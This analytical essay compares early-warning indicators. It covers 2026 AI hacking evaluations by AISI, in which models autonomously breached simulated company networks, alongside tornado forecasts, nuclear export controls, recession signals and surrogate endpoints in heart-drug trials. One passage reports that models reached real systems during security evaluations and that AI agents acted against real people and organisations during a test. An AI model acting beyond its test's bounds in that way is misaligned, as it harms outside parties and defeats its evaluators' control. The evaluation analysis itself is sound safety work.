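In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It finished all 32 steps in only three of its ten attempts, according to Bowley (2026) in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached step 22 in its best run and step 11 in its worst. Bowley estimated that each success would cost $2,900 to $3,500, and that a human expert could do the same work in 14 hours for less. AISI estimates that a human would need roughly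 20 hours, which would make the costs about equal at Bowley's hourly rates.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier network, Zero Energy had strong security controls. Its builders had not deliberately planted any way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). On 1 December AISI reported that both of OpenAI's GPT-6 models had solved it without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168, far less than Bowley's estimate for the easier network eight months before.

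Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two of these models on a wider range of tasks. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on one set of attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a set that involves real software and hardware, the rate rose from 17% to 39% at the hard level, and neither model solved anything at the top level. These gains are large but more gradual than a jump from 0% to 100%. As with ten-step problems, moderate improvements at each step of a long attack can produce a sudden rise in the success rate of the whole attack.

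Several conditions in the December test favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave the model a head start. The sample was also small, and twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 75%. But a higher rate wouldn't change much, since an attacker with a 75% chance at $168 a try can try again.

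Evidence from real networks came more slowly. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. Software makers then issued security fixes at record rates, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

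The feared event seemed to happen in October. With the help of AI models, security researchers had found two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Amazon found signs that attackers had been trying to exploit the flaws since 17 October, days before they became public, according to Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*. By 22 October the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts. Yet German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Japanese banks had still gone offline.

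Some attacks did succeed later in the month. According to *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026), the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by 29 October, and another company, Dream, described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers linked to the American government. SC Media UK ran the headline *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The number of attempts in late October suggested a catastrophe, but few break-ins were confirmed. Reports of harm can also give false alarms, as when the security company Sophos reported a successful attack and then withdrew the report.

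On 24 November the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers had adopted automated tools made for security testing, often running them on cheap open models. The NCSC judged that these tools exploited no new weaknesses and gave the typical attacker no new capability. They made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

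The table puts the main signals in order of date.

| Date | Signal | What it showed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 | OpenAI was likely to train a larger model | When it would arrive, and whether it could hack |
| February 2026 | AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking tasks fell to 4.7 months | Hacking skill was growing faster than AISI had thought | Whether anyone would use it for crime |
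| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview beat the small simulated network | A model could carry out a whole attack unaided | How it would do against a better-protected network |
| Late October 2026 | Millions of attempts on the PHP flaws, few confirmed successes, no reports of mass exploitation | Attackers would try a new flaw almost at once | How much AI helped them, and whether successes would spread |
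| 24 November 2026 | The NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September | Real attackers were using AI at scale | How much damage they did, and what stronger models would add |
| 1 December 2026 | Both GPT-6 models beat AISI's hardest simulated network | Better protection was no longer enough to stop the best models in a test | Whether human defenders would stop them, and when criminals would have similar models |

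### What the 2026 signals were worth

Compute gave the longest notice but almost no detail. Someone who read Epoch AI's forecast in September 2025 had 14 months before the December test, but no reason to prepare for hacking in particular. The April result was far more specific about the kind of harm, and it still left useful time, since the rise that the NCSC later reported began about five months afterwards.

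That delay fits what was already known about how skills spread. In July, AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking skill of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Counting from April, criminals could have expected an open model like Mythos Preview between August and November. But the NCSC's findings suggest that the autumn attacks may not have depended on a model that skilled. If the attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses, older models may have been good enough all along, and the timing of the rise may have depended on when somebody packaged them into convenient tools. In that case the April test gave the right warning partly by luck, and the speed at which criminals were adopting the tools would have been a better guide.

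Records of harm were late as well as imprecise. Martin (2026) wrote on 3 November, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC said AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two statements may describe different trends, since attacks can become more automated without becoming more numerous. But if they describe the same one, the people best placed to see it had not yet confirmed it about two months after it began.

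Testing a model can itself cause harm. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means. In a separate incident, AI agents acted against real people and organisations during a routine AISI test. Evaluators can't use a test's score to predict damage that happens during the test. Only an earlier indicator, such as a previous model's results, could have helped them do that.

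The December test allows a fairly specific forecast. AISI had published results for GPT-6 Astra by 28 September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one that could beat Zero Energy would appear between late January and late April 2027. AISI cautions that its measurements of the gap don't show whether open models will match the recent jumps as quickly. The forecast also doesn't cover which criminals would use such a model. Still, it gives a kind of attack and a rough date, which is much more than compute could offer. The NCSC acted without waiting for records of harm, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as the test results.

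New models are becoming too capable for these tests to measure, much as happened with METR's long tasks. Five months of work went into Zero Energy, which was useful for only a single round of testing. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, said that the institute had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". Once every new model beats a network, testers can no longer use it to distinguish a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one. Chip counts have no such upper limit. A regulator who replaced chip counts with tests would depend on people building harder tests faster than developers build better models.

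The next test could include active defenders, as RAND recommends. According to the NCSC, the automated tools criminals now use are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders might stop many attacks that would succeed on an unmonitored network. Testers could count an attack as a success only if the defenders fail to notice it in time. The score would then depend on detection, which affects whether real attacks do damage, and testers could still get a score before a model's release, as AISI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. The score would also depend on the defenders' skill, and an average company's defenders are probably less skilled than those AISI would hire.

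## Whether the same pattern holds in weather, nuclear, economic and medical warning

AI warnings are too recent to have much of a track record. Tornado forecasters, nuclear inspectors, economists and drug regulators have been interpreting early signs for decades, and in most of these fields someone has counted hits and false alarms. If warnings generally become vaguer as causal distance grows, those records should show it.

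### Tornadoes

*The Influence of Weather Watch Type on the Quality of Tornado Warnings* (Krocak and Brooks, 2021) describes three levels of American forecast. The national Storm Prediction Center publishes *outlooks* one to eight days ahead. When it expects dangerous storms within hours, it issues a *watch* for a region, usually lasting four to eight hours. Local offices of the National Weather Service issue a *warning* for a much smaller area, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. Each level is based on conditions one causal step closer to the harm: a weather pattern over much of the continent, then air that could feed rotating storms, then one storm that seems about to produce a tornado.

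Severe weather outlooks are less detailed for days further ahead. *SPC Convective Outlooks*, by Grams and Bunting, explains that forecasters give separate probabilities for tornadoes, wind and hail on days 1 and 2. On day 3 they give one combined probability for all three, because they are less sure what type of storm will form. For days 4 to 8 they can only mark areas with a 15% or 30% chance of severe weather, or write that predictability is too low.

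The outlooks also get less accurate the further ahead they are issued. *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks* (Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher, 2018) scored them on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than the historical average for that place and date. Outlooks for any kind of severe weather scored 0.055 on day 2 and 0.028 on day 3, a loss of about half the skill in one day. Outlooks for tornadoes alone scored 0.049 on day 1, slightly below the day 2 score for all severe weather. Forecasting a specific type of storm seems to reduce skill about as much as forecasting one day further ahead.

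Watches and warnings are harder to rank. Christenberry, Lamers and colleagues checked 1,901 tornado watches in *A Multi-Tiered Verification of SPC Tornado Watches (2003–08)*. Of these, 44% met the official standard of two tornadoes or one strong one, and about 57% contained at least one tornado. According to the Storm Prediction Center, the delay between a watch and the first tornado was about two hours in 2000, and the median watch area was about 24,000 square miles, roughly the size of West Virginia.

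*Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) reports an average lead time of 15.6 minutes between 2012 and 2016 for tornadoes that forecasters warned of in advance. The National Weather Service aims for a false-alarm rate of no more than 71%. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that it met this goal in nine of 12 years, so a warning is right roughly 30% of the time.

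| Forecast | Typical notice | Area and period | How often a tornado follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 2 hours | About 24,000 square miles for 4–8 hours | 57% |
| Warning | 16 minutes | Part of one storm's path for 30–60 minutes | About 30% |

Judged by false alarms, the warning is therefore a worse indicator than the watch, although it is closer to the harm. It also catches about the same share of tornadoes. In Krocak and Brooks's data, about 60% of the tornadoes between late 2007 and 2017 struck inside a tornado watch. In Brooks and Correia's yearly figures for 2008 to 2016, an average of 59% had a warning in advance.

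Comparing how often watches and warnings are followed by a tornado is unfair to warnings, because a watch covers much more land and time. Suppose a watch covers 24,000 square miles for six hours and contains three tornadoes on average, while a warning covers 300 square miles for 45 minutes and contains 0.3. That is one tornado per 48,000 square-mile-hours for the watch and one per 750 for the warning, so someone inside the warning area is about 64 times as likely to be near a tornado in any given hour. A state official deciding whether to call in extra crews may still find the watch more reliable, because the official cares whether a tornado strikes anywhere in the state.

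The false-alarm rate also depends on how much evidence forecasters want before they act. Forecasters began to require more in 2012, apparently in response to criticism after a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri. Brooks and Correia found that the share of tornadoes with advance warning fell from 70% in 2011 to about 50% in the following years, while false alarms fell by much less. The forecasters' ability to tell dangerous storms from harmless ones hadn't changed. Two indicators may therefore have different false-alarm rates only because the people using them require different amounts of evidence.

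Warnings at the same distance can also differ widely. Forecasters label a few watches "particularly dangerous situations" when they are confident of strong tornadoes. Almost 80% of the 151 such watches that Christenberry and colleagues studied met the official standard, compared with 44% of all watches. Warnings inside these watches had an average lead time of 15.1 minutes, compared with 5.5 minutes for warnings outside any watch. Krocak and Brooks can't tell whether this is because the watch puts local forecasters on alert or because the weather on those days is easier to interpret.

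Better tools have made severe weather forecasts more accurate and specific without shortening their lead times. Hitchens and Brooks (2014) found that the skill of outlooks at every lead time rose between 1999 and 2011. Herman and colleagues describe Day 2 outlooks that combined all types of severe weather, but these outlooks now give separate probabilities for tornadoes. *A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts* (2022) reports that a machine-learning system clearly beat human forecasters on days 4 and 5, though its skill also declined beyond day 5. The National Severe Storms Laboratory's *2025 In a Flash* (2025) describes a newer system that helped forecasters alert emergency crews in a Missouri county more than two hours before a strong tornado. That is as much notice as a watch gives, for a much smaller area, though one success in a laboratory's own annual report is weak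 evidence.

Tornadoes are probably the best case for the law, since forecasters lose detail about place, time and type of storm as causal distance grows. But the amount of detail lost varies, and the loss doesn't come with more false alarms.

### Nuclear goods and materials

Countries that export nuclear technology sort goods by what else a buyer could do with them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What is the difference between the Part 1 and Part 2 Guidelines?* explains the two lists its members use. The "trigger list" covers items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use, whose sale triggers international inspections. The second list covers dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could make a major contribution to a weapons programme. According to the UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology*, items on the trigger list carry the highest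 proliferation risk.

Distance from a bomb would give a different ranking. A rotor for a gas centrifuge, the spinning cylinder that separates the useful form of uranium from the rest, is on the trigger list. To get from a rotor to a bomb, a state has to assemble thousands of centrifuges, enrich uranium for months, turn it into metal, shape the metal and build the device. A triggered spark gap is much closer to a finished bomb, since this fast electrical switch can fire the detonators. But spark gaps are only on the dual-use list, because hospitals also use them in machines that break up kidney stones. An order for centrifuge rotors therefore gives an earlier and more specific warning. The buyer may still not want a weapon, because power stations also need enriched uranium.

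Dual-use goods can cause disastrous false alarms. In 2002, most American intelligence agencies treated Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes as evidence that it was building centrifuges. Iraq wanted them for artillery rockets, and the mistake helped make the case for war. The tubes were a worse indicator than centrifuge rotors because rockets need similar tubes, even though tubes meant for centrifuges would have been as far from a bomb as rotors are.

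A narrow list has the opposite weakness. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* explains that a secret weapons programme (Iraq's, before the 1991 Gulf War) had bought uncontrolled dual-use goods and used them to make trigger-list items itself. Anyone watching only for finished nuclear equipment would have missed it. The group added the dual-use list in 1992, accepting a vaguer indicator further upstream to miss fewer programmes. MIRI's proposal to control training runs far smaller than today's largest makes a similar trade-off.

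The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, measures distance more directly. Its *conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn a material into the metal parts of a bomb, excluding the time to move the material or assemble the device. The agency's goal for *timely detection* depends on this time. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material at which the agency can no longer rule out a bomb.

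| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detect a diversion within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Their pure oxides and similar compounds | The same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same elements in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, or 10 tonnes of natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

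The agency also plans for a 90% chance of detecting a diversion when it wants high assurance, and for a false-alarm probability of no more than about 5%. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that an advisory group proposed the numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. For the most dangerous material, the month allowed for detection is longer than the time needed to make bomb parts. A state that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have the parts about three weeks before the month was up.

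These goals use distance to decide how often inspectors look, but not how far to trust what they find. Missing plutonium is very close to a bomb and has few innocent explanations, but measurement error is one of them. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, without any theft. The goals also apply only to sites and materials that inspectors know about, so they don't cover secret plants.

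There is no public count of how often flagged exports turned out to be for weapons, so the nuclear hit rate can't be compared with the tornado figures.

### Recessions

An inverted *yield curve* is a well-known and good distant indicator of American recessions. The curve inverts when long-term government bonds pay less interest than short-term ones, though they usually pay more. An inversion usually means that investors expect the central bank to cut interest rates, as it does in a slump. High short-term rates also discourage borrowing, which reduces orders, then output and jobs. An inversion is therefore at least three causal links from a recession.

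In 2018, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco found that the yield curve had inverted 6 to 24 months before each of the nine recessions since 1955, with one false alarm in the mid-1960s. The curve inverted again in 2019, and a recession began in February 2020. That made ten recessions after 11 inversions, although the pandemic, which no bond investor foresaw, caused the last recession.

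This record is less impressive than it looks because two years is a long window. With ten recessions in 65 years, a recession would start in the two years after a randomly chosen date about 30% of the time. Ten out of 11 is still far better than that, and tornado warnings are correct much less often.

The Conference Board, a business research group, publishes an index intended to turn about seven months before the economy. It combines ten measures, including factory orders, building permits, unemployment claims, share prices and an interest-rate spread similar to the yield curve. Most of these are causally closer to a recession than the yield curve is.

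Both indicators warned of a recession in 2022. The gap between ten-year and three-month Treasury yields, a common version of the yield curve, turned negative that October and stayed negative until December 2024. By spring 2023 the New York Fed's model, which uses this gap, put the chance of a recession within a year at about 70%. The Conference Board's index fell month after month, and in October 2022 the Board put the chance of a recession within 12 months at 96%. It dropped its recession signal in February 2024. The American economy grew by 2.9% in 2023 and 2.8% in 2024.

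An indicator even closer to recession also failed. The economist Claudia Sahm devised a rule that signals a recession once the three-month average unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The signal usually comes soon after a recession has begun, so the rule has almost no lead time, but its record had been excellent. It signalled a recession in the summer of 2024, and none followed. Sahm doubted the signal, partly because unemployment had risen through immigration adding people to the labour market as well as through layoffs.

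The three indicators were at different causal distances from a recession, and all three were wrong within about two years. Events other than a recession had begun to produce the same readings. Inflation had reached 9% in 2022, and the central bank had raised its interest rate from near zero to more than 5%. Investors could expect rates to fall as inflation fell, without a recession. The yield curve's causal distance from a recession was the same as in 1973 or 2007, but an inversion had become a less specific sign of one.

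### Heart drugs and surrogate endpoints

Doctors testing a drug often can't wait for the outcome that matters, such as death or a stroke, so they measure a *surrogate endpoint*, which changes sooner. For example, they may measure blood pressure in place of strokes. A surrogate endpoint is usually very close to the outcome in the causal chain, sometimes only one link away.

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had many extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them on the reasonable assumption that this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this assumption. It first gave the drugs to patients who had survived a heart attack and kept only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. It then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

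The drugs encainide and flecainide had the required effect on the surrogate but more than doubled the death rate. In a trial reported in 1991, 63 of 755 patients on a drug (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators attributed 43 of the 63 deaths and 16 of the 26 to irregular heart rhythms.

The extra beats were a sign of danger. The usual explanation is that the drugs also slowed electrical signals through damaged heart muscle, which can set off a fatal rhythm, especially when the blood supply fails again. The surrogate didn't capture that effect, so a doctor watching the heart monitor could see the drug reduce one risk but not that it raised another.

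A standard that the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 explains the failure. In simple terms, once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict the outcome any better. The data-processing inequality depends on the same condition. CAST did not meet it, because treatment strongly affected the outcome even among patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress.

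A drug can improve a surrogate measure, such as cholesterol, without helping patients live longer. In 2006 Pfizer abandoned torcetrapib, which lowered "bad" cholesterol by about a quarter and raised "good" cholesterol by about 70%. In a trial of some 15,000 people, 93 of those taking it died, compared with 59 in the control group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which may be part of the reason. Other surrogates work well. Regulators accept the amount of HIV in the blood as evidence that a new HIV drug works, because lowering it has reliably kept patients alive.

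The heart trial differs from the other cases because the doctors changed the indicator, whereas a tornado forecaster only observes the sky. A measure can predict well while people only observe it, then fail once they try to change it. The same could happen with compute. It may predict capability fairly well while developers buy as much of it as they can, but a strict limit on training compute would give them a strong reason to improve capability in ways the limit doesn't count.

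### Distance, other uses and other routes

False alarms depend on what else could produce the signal (for goods and chips, their other uses), and misses depend on how many other routes lead to the harm.

The number of links matters less, because several reliable links can lose less than one unreliable link. The table compares the cases on all three, though counting the links is partly a matter of judgement.

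| Signal | Links to the event | What else could produce it | Routes to the event without it | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado watch | Two | Weather that brings only wind, hail or nothing | Tornadoes in less threatening weather | Right 57% of the time |
| Tornado warning | One | Storms that never produce a tornado | Tornadoes that forecasters don't see coming | Right about 30% of the time |
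| Order for centrifuge rotors | Five or so | Civil uranium enrichment | Plutonium, or rotors made at home | No public count |
| Order for spark gaps | One or two | Medical machines | Other kinds of switch | No public count |
| Inverted yield curve | Three or more | Falling inflation | Sudden shocks | Right in 10 of 12 cases |
| Suppressed extra heartbeats | One or two | Drugs that also harm the heart | Deaths from other causes | Badly wrong in CAST |
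| Large AI training run | Three or four | Chatbots, coding tools, protein models | Better methods, distillation, more inference | Too early to say |

A signal's causal distance from the event is a poor guide to how often the signal was right. Of the signals with a hit rate, the yield curve is the furthest from its event and was right most often, while the tornado warning is the closest and was right least often. The comparison is crude, because "a recession within two years" is a much broader event than "a tornado in this area within the hour", and a handful of cases can't prove a rule. But the differences within each field also suggest that distance is a poor guide. Aluminium tubes and centrifuge rotors are equally far from a bomb, and the yield curve of 2022 was as far from a recession as the yield curve of 2007. In both pairs, the vaguer signal had more innocent explanations.

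The explanation based on other uses also has a weakness. Once a recession has failed to arrive, it is easy to list other things the inversion could have meant, so the explanation can fit almost any result. It is useful only if someone counts the alternatives in advance. Export officials do this when they decide which list an item belongs on, but economists had no agreed list of harmless reasons for an inversion. People can usually estimate causal distance before anything happens, and it remains the better guide to when and where harm will occur, as the tornado outlooks show.

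The nuclear and medical misses had little to do with how far the indicator was from the harm. Iraq's purchases escaped the trigger list because its engineers could make the listed items themselves, and the heart drugs killed through an effect that the monitors didn't measure.

AI compute is separated from dangerous capabilities by a middling number of causal links, but it has two other weaknesses as an indicator. First, like machine tools and carbon fibre, it has many other uses. Nearly everyone who buys AI chips wants them for something ordinary, so in the hypothetical year of 100 large training runs, an alarm at every run would be right only 4% of the time. Second, developers can reach dangerous capabilities by many other routes, and improving methods keep adding more. In both respects, AI compute resembles items on the nuclear dual-use list more than those on the trigger list.

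An AI equivalent of the trigger list would have to contain things that developers buy or build early and that have few other uses. A large collection of training tasks that reward a model for making a virus more transmissible might qualify, and a regulator could in principle learn of it before the training run began. Hacking is harder to cover because defenders, like the researchers who found the PHP flaws, want the same skill as attackers. A high score on a hacking test is much closer to harm than a chip order is, but the skill it measures, like the spark gap, has legitimate uses even at the last step before harm.
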